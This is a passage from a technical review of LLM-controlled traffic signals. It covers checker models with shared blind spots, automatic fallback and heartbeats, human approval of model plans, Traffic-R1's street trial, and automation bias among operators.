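
The published procedure does not block an answer that fails. The controller uses the new weights anyway, so drivers experience the mistake the first time it occurs. The system stores the answer with the verdict and the reasons for it, and the LLM can learn from that record if a similar incident happens later.

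Wei and colleagues compared the full system with the conventional controller alone, an LLM given only the task and the incident, and an LLM also given step-by-step instructions but no past cases. In the crash test described earlier, each of the simpler LLM versions achieved 58% of the full system's reduction in average delay. The past cases therefore account for a good part of the improvement.

They also tested two kinds of incident that the store did not cover: ambulances that needed priority and elderly pedestrians who walked slowly. The table gives results under heavy traffic with max-pressure control. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for DeepSeek-V3 and the second for GPT-4o.

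| Version | Average ambulance delay | Elderly pedestrians who crossed during the green |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure alone | 97.6 s | 30% |
| LLM with only the task and incident | 65.1 s / 71.5 s | 4% / 16% |
| Full system, first time | 5.2 s / 71.0 s | 84% / 98% |
| Full system, second time | 0 s / 6.3 s | 99% / 99% |

The simplest LLM version made crossing much harder for elderly pedestrians, and with DeepSeek-V3 only 4% of them finished in time. The signals stayed within the rules because the pedestrian phases still had their 30-second minimum, but the model failed to make the controller hold the green for longer. This is the clearest measured case of harm that a timing filter would miss.

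The store of past cases also matters for ordinary incidents. With a predictive controller in moderate traffic, GPT-4o without the store raised the average delay during roadworks from 55 to 60 seconds. With the store, the delay fell to 49 seconds.

Ambulance delay under GPT-4o fell from 71 seconds on the first attempt to 6 on the second, which is good evidence that the checker's feedback can help. However, both attempts dealt with the same incident, so the result shows learning from a repeated case and gives little evidence of how the model would handle a new incident.

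### When the checker has the same blind spots

In *Virtual Traffic Police*, one LLM both proposes the weights and checks them. It gets different instructions for each job, and a setting makes its answers more consistent when it checks. Checking weights against a written rule, such as "a blocked lane carries less traffic", may also be easier than proposing them. But the LLM relies on the same incident report for both jobs. If the report puts the crash in the wrong lane, the LLM can propose the wrong weights and then approve them because they match the report.

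The check on which lanes changed can also miss errors, because Wei and colleagues define the affected lanes as those the LLM inferred from the incident. If the LLM infers the wrong lanes and then changes exactly those lanes, its answer can pass.

HeraldLight uses a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to control the signals and ChatGPT as a critic. A separate module predicts queues and estimates how long each one needs to clear, and the signal model uses these estimates to choose a phase and a green time. The published procedure carries out the signal model's decision first. If the decision turns out to be faulty, ChatGPT writes a corrected version, and the signal model trains on the pair. The critic therefore does not stop a bad decision before it reaches the lights. Checking decisions beforehand would also add delay, and the signal model alone took an average of nine seconds to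 answer a small batch of requests.

Guo and colleagues count an output as faulty if it is incoherent, repetitive or breaks a constraint. On the busier Hangzhou dataset, faulty outputs fell from 558 of 6,048 (9.2%) to 9 of 5,525 (0.16%). Average travel time fell by only about 2% when they added the critic to a model already trained on ChatGPT's decisions. At one decision every 20 to 50 seconds, an intersection requires roughly 1,700 to 4,300 a day. At the lower error rate, about three to seven of these would be faulty, so the system would still need a filter.

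The second model's check is not fully independent, because ChatGPT, the critic, also made the decisions that the signal model first learned to imitate. If ChatGPT tends to misjudge a certain kind of queue, the signal model may have learned the same mistake, and ChatGPT may approve it. Both models also use the same queue forecasts.

How much this matters depends on how often the checker misses the errors that the first model actually makes:

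undetected errors = share of decisions that are wrong × share of those errors that the checker misses

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of decisions are wrong and the checker misses a tenth of the errors. Then 0.5% of decisions are undetected errors. If half the errors come from a report or habit that misleads both models, the checker misses all of those and a tenth of the others, or 55% altogether, and undetected errors rise to 2.75% of decisions. A checker's accuracy on random mistakes can therefore be misleading.

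Neither study measures how often the checker and the first model make the same mistake. Wei and colleagues report what happened to traffic, and Guo and colleagues count faulty outputs, but that count might miss a well-written answer based on a wrong reading of the road. Models with the same training or inputs probably share some errors. A stop-line detector or a fixed calculation gives a more independent check, but only for the errors it can detect.

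### Control programs written in advance

*EvoSignal* (October 2026) removes the LLM from live control. The LLM writes and revises a control program in advance, and the finished program then chooses the phases. The search for a program began with 11 simple ones based on ideas such as max-pressure and fair service. In each of 200 rounds, the LLM revised a program, a simulator tested it, and fixed calculations identified where queues formed and which phases got too little green. The search then kept the program with the best combined score for travel time, queues and waiting.

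The program decides every 30 seconds, and every phase change includes a five-second yellow. The simulator enforces this timing, so a badly written rule cannot shorten the yellow. A filter inside the program also catches priority scores that are invalid or outside the permitted range.

The researchers compared the program with 12 other controllers in five tests, three in Jinan and two in Hangzhou. Its average waiting time was 17% to 49% lower than that of the best other controller, depending on the test. On travel time it ranked first in one test and third or fifth in the rest, and it beat max-pressure by 1.3% to 5.7%. Part of its large lead on waiting time is probably because the search rewarded short waits directly, whereas a controller such as max-pressure is designed only to balance queues.

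An engineer can check how the program treats neglected phases by reading its code. Once a phase has gone more than four decisions without being chosen, it earns extra priority:

extra priority = 0.8 × (decisions since last chosen − 4) × (1 + 0.2 × vehicles waiting)

Suppose five vehicles are waiting to turn left and the program last chose their phase 10 decisions (five minutes) ago. The phase gets 0.8 × 6 × 2 = 9.6 extra points, about as much as 12 more waiting vehicles would add before the adjustments for congestion. The bonus keeps growing, so the program should eventually choose the phase.

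A second version of the program, tuned for short travel times and queues, starts the bonus only after 10 decisions and caps it at eight points. Because of the cap, a small queue could wait indefinitely if the other phases stay busy enough. In the first Jinan test, this version cut average travel time from 278 to 272 seconds but raised waiting time from 34 to 42 seconds. The researchers did not test each rule separately, so the cap may be only part of the reason for the longer waiting time.

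Reading the code is safer than relying on the LLM's description of it, since the researchers warn that a change may not match the model's explanation. Ordinary traffic tests can also miss problems. The search for short travel times and queues produced two programs, which ran under the same timing rules. On the quieter Hangzhou data, with about 3,000 vehicles an hour, their average waiting times differed by less than half a second. With an artificial 24,000 vehicles an hour on the same roads, the reported average and spread imply waiting times of about 118 seconds for one program and 508 for the other.

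## Automatic fallback when the model, its data or its connection fails

A safety filter can only check a decision that reaches it. If the model sends nothing, or works from false detector counts, something else has to choose the next green within seconds, often before an operator notices a problem. Conventional signals have long had automatic fallback for such cases, but some LLM prototypes have none. In *Large Language Model-Driven Traffic Signal Optimization for Reducing Energy Consumption*, Boonchuntuk, Buaprakhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 and related models choose a phase every 30 seconds in the CityFlow simulator. They report occasional malformed replies and acknowledge that their prototype has no safety layer or fallback controller. For real streets, they recommend checking every reply and, when one breaks a rule or the model's confidence is low, switching to a deterministic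 controller, which always gives the same output for the same input. A missed deadline is easier to detect than low confidence, because a model's confidence is hard to measure.

### Failures that need an answer within seconds

The responses in this table are typical engineering choices, and a city could reasonably choose others.

| Failure | How the system detects it | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
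| No reply in time | A deadline passes | A conventional controller chooses the next phase |
| Unreadable reply | A format check finds no valid phase or setting | The same conventional controller, after a retry if there is time |
| Lost connection | Regular messages from the other end stop | The local controller's own actuated or stored plan |
| Dead detector | It reports no vehicles for too long, or an impossible value | A set green for the affected phase in every cycle |
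| False detector | Its reading never changes, or disagrees with nearby detectors | A set green for that phase, or a stored plan if several detectors fail |
| Model service down | Requests fail at many intersections at once | Conventional control at all of them |

Retrying an unreadable reply takes time. In *LLM-Assisted Light*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo choose phases with the help of software tools, one of which checks the format of each answer and sends invalid ones back for revision. They describe no limit on the number of attempts and no controller that takes over if they all fail. If a system requested a decision ten seconds before the minimum green ended, CoLLMLight, which needs about one second per reply, could try several times. HeraldLight's signal model took an average of nine seconds to answer a small batch, so it would have no time for a second attempt.

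A deadline also limits delays caused by the model's indecision. Boonchuntuk and colleagues found that their model sometimes hesitated between two phases with similar queues, which delayed the change. The software must discard any reply that arrives after the deadline, because it is based on queues that have since changed.

When an LLM only adjusts a conventional controller, a lost connection is less urgent, but the last setting can become outdated. In the earlier crash example, the model has set the blocked eastbound lane's weight to zero, so east–west pressure is 6 and north–south pressure is 14. If the connection fails and a tow truck then clears the lane, the controller still gives no weight to the 12 vehicles waiting there. If the weight instead expires and returns to 1 while the crash is still there, east–west pressure rises to 16 and the blocked lane gets the green. An expiry time limits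 how long an outdated weight can cause harm, but a stop-line detector or a person is needed to establish whether the lane is open.

A dead detector can be worse than one that calls continuously, because an actuated controller skips a phase with no calls, so drivers waiting at the dead detector might never get a green. The usual remedy is to serve that phase in every cycle, as if a vehicle were waiting.

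The test for a dead detector has to depend on the time of day. If 300 vehicles an hour arrive at random, a working detector should register about 25 in five minutes, and the chance of it registering none is e⁻²⁵, or practically zero. At 30 vehicles an hour, the chance is e⁻²·⁵, or about 8%, so five minutes without a vehicle at night is only weak evidence of a fault. RSMP Nordic's message standard for roadside equipment has separate alarms for serious hardware errors and serious logic errors in detectors.

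### The fallback ladder

Control usually falls back from the LLM to adaptive or actuated control, then to a stored time-of-day plan, then to flashing lights, and finally to a dark signal. Each step needs less working equipment and responds less to traffic than the one before.

An LLM needs its server, its connection and its traffic data. Actuated control needs only the local controller and its detectors, although some adaptive systems also depend on a central computer. A time-of-day plan works without detectors, as long as the controller has its stored settings and the right time. Flashing needs only power and the independent flasher, and the conflict monitor can trigger it without going through the other fallback steps. A dark signal usually means that the power has failed, which software can't fix, so drivers get no instructions until the power returns or someone comes to direct traffic.

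The fallback software has to find the highest step whose inputs still work, which is not always the next step down. If the detectors fail but the LLM still responds, actuated control lacks the same data, so the system should go straight to the stored plan. If only the LLM service fails, the system should use actuated control, because the detectors still work and a stored plan would not use their data. The software therefore needs to check the model, the connection and the detectors separately.

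Cities already buy equipment with the lower fallback steps built in. The Boston Transportation Department's *BTD Actuated Controller Spec* (2024) requires actuated operation and provisions for backup. It also requires the controller to retain its settings without an internal battery, so the stored plan should survive a power cut.

Operators also need to see which step each intersection is using, because signals under a stored plan can look normal from the control room. RSMP Nordic's *Signal Exchange List* has separate status messages for the control mode, the current time plan, yellow flash and all red. If an LLM were added above these modes, the list would need another status to show whether the model is in control.

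### Timeouts, heartbeats and backup timers

A timeout applies to a single request, whereas a heartbeat checks that the connection still works between requests. One end sends a short message at regular intervals, and the other treats the connection as lost after several messages fail to arrive.

Suppose the central computer sends a heartbeat message every two seconds and the local controller falls back after three consecutive misses. The controller then detects a lost connection in about six seconds. If the network loses 1% of messages at random, the chance of losing a given three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. An intersection gets 43,200 heartbeats a day, so it would fall back needlessly about once every 23 days. With a limit of two misses, this would happen about four times a day. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent than calculated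 here.

A working connection can still carry bad data. *Traffic Signal Equipment*, an undated purchasing specification from the dial-up modem era, requires separate panel indications for a carrier signal and for valid data. An LLM system needs the same distinction because a server can keep sending heartbeats after the model has stopped responding. A stricter test would accept a heartbeat only if the model had recently given a valid response to current traffic data.

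The local controller needs its own way to end central control, because a failed central computer cannot order it to do so. A backup timer in the cabinet restarts with every central command. If the timer runs out before another command arrives, the controller drops the last command and returns to its own plan. Boston's specification also requires time-base coordination, in which each controller times its cycle by its own clock. Neighbouring signals can then keep their offsets without a connection if their clocks agree. A five-second clock error would change the 29-second offset in the earlier example to 24 or 34 seconds.

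The backup timer has to suit the pace of the commands. TrafficClaw plans half an hour at a time. With a five-minute timer, the controller would abandon a good plan early, but with a 35-minute timer it could follow an old plan for more than half an hour after the agent had failed. Resending the current plan every minute solves this, because the timer can then be short even though the plan rarely changes. The computer should resend the plan only while the agent is working, or the controller will not switch to its backup when the agent fails.

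The American standard for messages between signal controllers and management systems may make such checks easier. The draft *NTCIP 1202 Version 04* (Joint Committee on the NTCIP, 2025) provides for an "external control local application" and includes a requirement to monitor when its data arrives. An LLM controller at the roadside might connect this way, and the monitoring would supply the time of its last input, which a backup timer needs. The draft also lists a watchdog for the connection to roadside units (the radios that communicate with vehicles) and a separate data item called "unitManualBackup".

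### Missing detector data in LLM-Assisted Light

An LLM can sometimes work around missing data while staying in control. Wang and colleagues tested this in the traffic simulator SUMO on a network of 18 Shanghai intersections, using traffic counts from video recorded in July 2021. At any moment, a sensor had a 10% chance of failing, which removed all vehicle data for one direction. GPT-4 Turbo could request queue lengths, incident reports and the advice of UniTSA, a reinforcement-learning controller.

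In the outage test, vehicles waited an average of 82.6 seconds under the LLM, 103.0 under UniTSA and 128.1 under max-pressure. Wang and colleagues report a 20.4% gain over UniTSA, but the averages differ by 20.4 seconds, or 19.8%, so they may have confused the units. In a separate test without sensor failures, the average wait was slightly shorter under UniTSA (79.4 seconds) than under the LLM (82.8).

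In one worked example, a detector reported that a lane was −100% full, while the opposite approach was 63% full. UniTSA recommended a green for left turns. The LLM identified the fault, inferred that the unmeasured queue might also be long, and gave the green to through traffic in both directions. It also recommended that staff inspect the approach.

This was a sensible choice, but a simple range check would also catch a negative occupancy. A conventional program could then substitute the reading from the opposite approach or the usual value for that hour. Wang and colleagues did not compare the LLM with such a program or with a fixed-time plan. Their result is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date and they describe no protection against missing data in the controllers they compared it with.

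In a later test of a milder data loss, traffic under CoLLMLight slowed only slightly when data from a neighbouring intersection went missing, but each intersection still had its own counts. Boonchuntuk and colleagues saw inconsistent or overly cautious decisions when traffic data were noisy, but did not report how often. A wrong queue reading that looks plausible is harder to handle than a missing reading or an obviously wrong one such as −100%, because it is harder to detect.

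### SIGMA's fallback without the LLM

*SIGMA* (Payra, Jagadish and colleagues, August 2026) tested what happens when the LLM fails but the rest of the controller keeps working. SIGMA uses a small language model, LLaMA-2-7B, only to read emergency messages such as "Ambulance approaching from North and going toward South." The model turns each message into 16 binary digits, one for each pair of entry and exit roads, with a 1 marking each movement that needs priority. A reinforcement-learning controller combines these priorities with queue and waiting-time data and chooses a phase every 30 seconds. The language model takes about 1.2 seconds, which is well within that interval.

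If the LLM times out or loses its connection, SIGMA sets all 16 numbers to zero and runs as a version called SIGMA-QW. This fallback is gentle because a trained controller still chooses phases from live traffic data. But 16 zeros also mean that there is no emergency, so the controller cannot distinguish a failed LLM from the absence of an emergency, even if an ambulance is on its way. The operator would need a separate alarm for LLM failures.

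Payra and colleagues simulated a single intersection and decided at random, before each run, whether the LLM would fail for the whole of it.

| Chance that the LLM fails in a run | Average emergency vehicle wait | Average wait, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 s | 77.5 s |
| 10% | 28.4 s | 76.8 s |
| 50% | 47.9 s | 76.2 s |
| 100% | 72.4 s | 74.9 s |

Without the LLM, emergency vehicles waited about three times as long. The average wait for all vehicles fell slightly because the controller no longer held up other traffic to let them through. A city that watched only average delay would see an improvement when the LLM failed. Even so, emergency vehicles waited less under SIGMA-QW than under ordinary actuated control (87 seconds) or a fixed plan (91 seconds).

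The expected result at failure rate p is a weighted average:

expected performance = (1 − p) × J_full + p × J_fallback

J_full is performance with the LLM and J_fallback is performance without it. Suppose the average delay is 40 seconds with the LLM and 46 without it, and the LLM fails 10% of the time. The expected delay is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 46 = 40.6 seconds. Applied to SIGMA's table, the same formula gives emergency waits of 28.4 seconds at a 10% failure rate and just under 48 at 50%. The reported values match so closely that the two middle rows add almost no information about emergency waits. The throughput figures do not match the formula, which predicts about 9.4 vehicles per interval at a 10% failure rate, while Payra and colleagues report 9.98.

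The average emergency wait also doesn't show the longest waits. According to Payra and colleagues, 99.2% of emergency vehicles waited less than a minute with the LLM, compared with 84.7% without it. If the 84.7% figure and the 72-second average are both right, the other 15.3% waited at least 141 seconds on average. The percentages need checking because they supposedly come from 50 observed waits, and neither corresponds to a whole number of waits out of 50.

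Payra and colleagues also prove a limit on how much performance the controller can lose when they remove the emergency goal from its reward:

largest loss = α × R ÷ (1 − γ)

Here α is the weight of the emergency goal, R is the largest possible reward for one goal in a single step, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With their settings of α = 2 and γ = 0.95, the limit is 40R, which is too loose to predict an ambulance's delay. As they point out, the limit also leaves out the effect of losing the LLM's information, so the evidence on full fallback comes only from the simulation.

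The test covers only cases where the LLM stops working. If the LLM produced a valid-looking set of priorities for the wrong road, the fallback would not start. The researchers ran their tests on four simulated Kolkata intersections without the LLM, so those results describe the fallback version under ordinary traffic.

A city could reduce the loss with older technology. Boston requires its controllers to support 12 preemption operations, in which a signal interrupts its normal plan for an emergency vehicle or a train. If an ambulance can trigger preemption directly at the intersection, it still gets priority when the LLM fails. Payra and colleagues also note that a rule-based program could supply the 16 numbers.

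### When one outage affects every intersection

The formula gives the same average whether failures occur at different times or all at once, but drivers would notice the difference. On a route through ten intersections with the 40-second and 46-second delays above, the average total delay is 406 seconds in both cases if each LLM is unavailable 10% of the time. If the LLMs fail independently, about 93% of trips meet no more than two intersections in fallback and are delayed by 400 to 412 seconds. If all ten depend on one service, 90% of trips are delayed by 400 seconds and 10% by 460 seconds.

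The real delay in a shared outage could exceed 460 seconds. An intersection in fallback may work well while its neighbours still adapt to its queues, but if they all fall back together, a queue at one can block the next. SIGMA's tests cannot measure this because they cover only single intersections. If J_fallback comes from tests in which one intersection fails at a time, the formula will underestimate the delay from a citywide outage.

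An ambulance that crossed five intersections and waited SIGMA's average time at each would wait about two minutes in total with the LLM and six without it. If the LLMs had failed at only half of the intersections, the extra wait would be about two minutes instead of four.

Outages may also be more likely when a city most needs the model. A storm can both cut communications and cause crashes, and a major incident can overload a shared service with requests. If the LLM fails 1% of the time overall but during 30% of emergencies, the expected emergency wait is 0.7 × 23.5 + 0.3 × 72.4 = 38 seconds, against 24 seconds if failures were unrelated to emergencies. SIGMA's random draws do not include this link between failures and emergencies. A shared outage would also produce many calls for human help at once.

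Running a small model such as Traffic-R1 at each intersection reduces dependence on a single service. Local models can still fail together if they all receive the same faulty update, so a city should install updates at a few intersections first. Before relying on an LLM service, the city should also simulate disconnecting it across a whole network, because single-intersection tests don't show how queues spread between intersections.

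### Preventing repeated switching

A service that keeps failing and recovering can make a signal switch repeatedly between the LLM and its fallback. Each controller may then reverse the other's changes. If the two use different offsets, the signal may also need several cycles after each switch to get back in step with its neighbours, and the next switch may always come before it does. SIGMA's test cannot show this problem because the LLM either works or fails for a whole run.

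Two rules prevent most repeated switching between the LLM and fallback. A minimum stay keeps the intersection in fallback for a set time after every failure. Hysteresis makes the test for returning to the LLM stricter than the test for leaving it. For example, the system might drop the LLM after three missed replies but take it back only after ten minutes without a miss.

Suppose the service fails for 30 seconds every five minutes. A system that enters fallback at every failure and leaves it at every recovery switches 24 times an hour. If it must stay in fallback for at least ten minutes each time, it can enter no more than about six times an hour, for a total of roughly 12 switches. If it also requires ten minutes of uninterrupted replies before leaving, it switches once and stays in fallback until the service is stable. During this time, the software can test the LLM by sending it live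 traffic data without using its answers.

The minimum stay adds little delay in ordinary traffic. If the service fails for one minute a day, a ten-minute stay raises the time in fallback from 0.07% to 0.7% of the day. If the average delay is 40 seconds under the LLM and 46 seconds in fallback, this adds less than 0.04 seconds to the daily average. An ambulance that arrives during the nine extra minutes of fallback could be delayed far more, which is another reason to keep emergency priority independent of the LLM.

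When a shared service recovers, the intersections should return to LLM control after random delays of up to five minutes, because hundreds of requests in the same second could overload the service and cause another outage. Before returning, each intersection should discard the LLM's old advice and send fresh counts. The LLM should take over only at the next phase decision, so that the current green finishes normally.

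## Feedback mode: people approve and correct the model's plans

*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes a proposed LLM framework for traffic signals with autonomous, feedback and human takeover modes. Automatic fallback starts only when software detects a failure, so it can miss a plan that is complete, legal and on time but wrong for the street. Feedback mode relies on a person to notice such a plan. The protection this mode gives depends on what people have time to check and how often they catch mistakes.

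### What people have time to approve

Take a city with 1,200 intersections and 90-second cycles:

cycle decisions per hour = 1,200 × (3,600 ÷ 90) = 48,000

If each check took ten seconds, the city would need 133 operators working without a break. Each cycle contains several phase choices, so approving every choice made by a controller such as LLMLight would take several times as many operators.

People have time to approve plans. If each intersection has five time-of-day plans and engineers review every plan once a month, they read 6,000 plans a month. At five minutes each, that takes 500 hours, which is enough work for about three full-time engineers. People also have time to review exceptions. If software refers one cycle decision in 1,000 to a person, 48 arrive each hour, and reviewing them at two minutes each keeps two operators busy most of the time. The other 47,952 decisions each hour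 take effect without approval, so most of the system is in autonomous mode, even if the city calls it something else.

*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a German railway pilot in which software recommends how to resolve conflicts between trains. Software could already detect these conflicts, but dispatchers resolved them from experience. The new assistant is mainly meant to help when many conflicts arise at once. Its recommendations currently appear on a separate display beside the central control system, and DB InfraGO plans to integrate the two. Integration should help dispatchers act on good recommendations faster, but it may also make it easier to accept bad ones without thinking.

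### Approval before a change and correction afterwards

If a person must approve each plan before it runs, fixed checks should first remove any plan that breaks a timing rule. The operator then compares the proposed plan with the current one and approves, edits or rejects it. The current plan keeps running during the review, so the operator's absence delays an improvement but cannot put a bad plan into effect.

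Human approval works as a safeguard only if the model has no other way to change the signals. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about computer networks, where a model may be allowed to draft a change but not apply it. The paper defines each level of autonomy by the tools that read data, the tools that change settings, and the checks that the system cannot bypass. The review found fairly strong evidence for models that look up information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for models that change settings.

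With correction afterwards, the change takes effect at once and the operator can undo it. Good changes help sooner, but drivers bear the cost of a bad one until somebody reverses it. Acting first is better when

(1 − p) × b × w > p × h × r

Here p is the share of changes that are wrong, b is the benefit per minute of a good change, w is the wait for approval in minutes, h is the harm per minute of a bad change, and r is the number of minutes before someone reverses it. Suppose 5% of changes are wrong, approval takes three minutes and reversal takes ten. If b and h are both 1, the left side is 2.85 and the right side is 0.5, so the system should act first. If h is 10 instead, the right side rises to 5 and the system should wait for approval. The system could therefore move five seconds of green between two queues without waiting, but it should get approval before shortening the crossing time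 outside a hospital. The formula optimistically assumes that the reviewer notices every bad change.

Corrections can also train the model, because an operator's edit records what the model proposed and what the person preferred. Before Traffic-R1 was deployed, Zou and colleagues trained it on corrections from traffic experts, who replaced suggested actions that had failed a check.

An approval is weaker evidence than an edit, because the person may not have read the plan. Suppose the model drafts 1,000 plans, 50 are wrong, and the reviewers catch 20. If the developers treat every approved plan as a good example, the training data contain 20 corrections and 30 bad plans marked as good. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* of a feedback loop like this, where training reinforces the effects of poor oversight. Developers could reduce the problem by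 training only on edited plans and approved plans that later traffic measurements support.

### Entering plans by chat

In Chat2SPaT, an LLM interprets an engineer's description and scripts calculate the signal plan. The same engineer approves the result, and can check a chart of every signal's colour through the cycle and correct the plan with another message. Of the 306 test descriptions that Wang and colleagues wrote, 118 were edits of this kind.

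A plan counted as correct only if every signal had the right colour in every second, and each test was run three times. The accuracy of more than 94% given earlier holds only for the best model in each language, and no model reached 92% across both languages.

| Model | English | Chinese | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 89.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.3% | 94.6% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.1% | 92.2% | 89.1% |
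| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

When the engineer gave a start and an end time, the LLM sometimes added an unneeded duration and got it wrong. The scripts now ignore that figure. In other cases, the LLM paired the crosswalk on the north side with northbound traffic, probably because both names contain "north". Northbound cars leave the intersection over that crosswalk, so the pairing would send them towards people with a walk signal. Wang and colleagues solved this by having the LLM write "default" and letting a script fill in the right movement.

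The scripts check for conflicts and short walk signals, but they cannot detect a legal plan that differs from what the engineer meant, such as one with a left turn of 42 seconds instead of 24. At GPT-4o's overall error rate, 6,000 drafts would include about 490 wrong plans. If engineers caught 90% of them, about 49 would still reach the street. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the engineer still has to compare the chart with the request.

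### Traffic-R1's street trial

Traffic-R1's live trial covered ten connected intersections in the central business district of a large Chinese city that Zou and colleagues do not name. The intersections are four-way junctions on main roads, spaced 600 to 800 metres apart. The network carries more than 55,000 vehicles a day, and the busiest intersection can carry over 21,000.

To collect traffic data, a vision model detected and classified vehicles in camera images, and radar measured their distance from the intersection. The roads had more lanes than the simulated ones, so the researchers combined lanes that served the same movement. City rules required a pedestrian phase during the morning and evening peaks.

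Zou and colleagues write that regulation and safety requirements rule out full online control by Traffic-R1, so they used the model in two ways. For routine traffic, a conventional forecasting program trained on the previous 30 days of data predicted the next day's flows. Traffic-R1 drafted a signal plan from the forecast, and experts at the traffic authority revised it where needed and gave final approval. During incidents, the model could adjust the signals immediately while experts supervised. It ran on a central server and took less than two seconds to answer on average, a speed that matters only for incidents because routine plans are prepared a day ahead.

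For six weeks, the city alternated weekly between this arrangement and its old procedure, in which operators set the signals manually. The researchers measured queues on weekdays from 4 p.m. to 7.30 p.m., excluding public holidays.

| Measure | Manual control | Traffic-R1 with expert review | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | 9.3% |
| Maximum queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | 4.4% |
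| Staff time per day | "2+" hours | "0.5+" hours | about 75% |

Li and colleagues point out that the queue results have no unit. The average queue was about three cars shorter if the unit is vehicles, but less than one car length shorter if it is metres.

The staff figures are also imprecise. If "2+" means anything from 2 to 2.9 hours and "0.5+" means 0.5 to 0.9, the saving is between 55% and 83%. It is unclear whether these hours include the time experts spent revising the next day's plan, since the researchers say all the measurements came from the evening peak.

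Each arrangement ran for only three weeks, or at most 15 evenings. Li and colleagues also note that nobody matched the weeks for traffic demand or reported the uncertainty in the results. If the city had picked the three Traffic-R1 weeks at random, there would be a one in 20 chance that all three had shorter queues than every manual week through luck alone. The published averages don't show whether all three did. Alternating the weeks gives some protection against a gradual change in traffic, but whichever arrangement went second ran a week later on average. If that was Traffic-R1 and queues were already shrinking by one unit a week, that decline would account for about a third of its 3.2-unit advantage.

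Three of the seven authors, including the lead author, list an affiliation with PCITECH, a Chinese technology company, so the company has an interest in a good result. Outsiders cannot easily check the trial without the city's name.

The headline figures also differ. The abstract of an earlier version reported that average queues fell by over 5% and operator workload by half, and its introduction attributed similar figures to "parallel trials". Zou and colleagues kept the lower figures in the abstract of the version they published at the ACL conference in July 2026. These figures are consistent with reductions of 9.3% and 75%, but they could also come from a different comparison. The ACL abstract also describes the model as managing signals "in production", which leaves out the experts who approve its routine plans.

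### Why the trial cannot isolate the model

The plan used on the street combined a traffic forecast, the model's draft and the experts' revisions, along with supervised changes during incidents. Zou and colleagues do not report how many drafts the experts changed or by how much, so the trial's average queue of 31.3 does not show whether the model would have beaten manual control by itself. For example, the unrevised drafts might have produced an average queue of 33, which is better than manual control, or 36, which is worse. The experts' revisions could have reduced either to 31.3.

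Experts worked in both sets of weeks, so the trial compared experts setting signals by hand with experts who had a forecast and a draft plan. Zou and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as better performance than human experts. The forecast may account for much of the gain, because it let experts prepare for the next day's traffic. Adding weeks in which experts received the forecast but wrote the plan themselves would help separate the effect of the forecast from that of the draft. The researchers could also save every draft and simulate it alongside the approved version. Neither test would show whether Traffic-R1 beats a good adaptive controller, which the trial did not include.

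The trial also has no separate results for incidents, so its live use adds no evidence on incident handling beyond the 85% agreement with traffic managers on written incidents. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the small scale and the agencies' restrictions prevented a detailed analysis of instability caused by hallucination. The trial is reasonable evidence that a traffic authority can use an LLM in its daily planning while keeping the final decision, and that this may save staff time. However, they do not report how often the model made mistakes or how often the experts caught them.

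### Shanghai and Beijing

Two Chinese cities announced larger or newer systems in July 2026. Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026) reported that Shanghai's traffic police were using an AI agent to reduce congestion at more than 1,200 intersections, on 15 major road sections and in five core areas. Average speeds rose by 4.1% at the intersections, 14.3% on the road sections and 12% in the core areas.

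In one case, the AI analysed traffic near Changhai Hospital and traced the jam to a full car park, which left cars queuing on the road. A controller with only queue counts cannot make this kind of diagnosis. The traffic authority then coordinated 20 intersections over 1.7 square kilometres. Navigation data showed that average speed rose 13.2% even though traffic had grown by 14.9%.

The article does not make clear who approves the signal changes. It calls the AI an assistant but also says, in its own quotation marks, that it has "taken over" the lights. A police technology official described an earlier version as producing fully automatic signal adjustments, which could mean that it only wrote them automatically or that it also carried them out. The current agent can also propose new lane layouts, which people must at least build. Xinhua also mentions signal control within milliseconds, but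 the LLM controllers described earlier need a second or more, so a conventional program probably handles the fastest decisions. Without a comparison area or the dates of the measurements, readers cannot tell how much the AI contributed to the speed gains.

Qianlong's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026) describes a smaller project in the Sidaokou area of Beijing. Cameras cover 13 intersections, and a "large AI model" adjusts the signal timings as traffic changes. According to the article, this is the city's first use of such a model for signals. The Chinese term is broader than "large language model", so the system may not use language.

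Qianlong reports a marked improvement at the 13 intersections but gives no figure, although the same article gives detailed results for a junction that another district rebuilt with wider cycle lanes and better turn signals. The article does not mention whether anyone approves the new timings. The two cities show that AI signal control has moved well beyond ten intersections, but neither article makes clear whether the systems run in feedback mode or autonomous mode.

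### How often people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people do not look at contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. For example, a model might propose a signal change for a crash in the westbound lane when the crash is in the eastbound one. An operator who approves the change without opening the camera view shows the weak form. An operator who sees the crash in the eastbound lane on camera and still approves the change shows the strong form, which an extra camera would not prevent.

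The traffic reports from China contain no measurements of this, so the best figures come from other work. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 experiment, an automated aid called Caskade recommended manoeuvres to the left or right. Participants followed its advice 75.3% of the time when it was correct and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent.

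Suppose 5% of signal plans were wrong, and operators rejected 43% of the wrong plans and a quarter of the good ones. Only about one rejection in 12 would then involve a wrong plan, so a high rejection rate is poor evidence that reviewers are catching errors.

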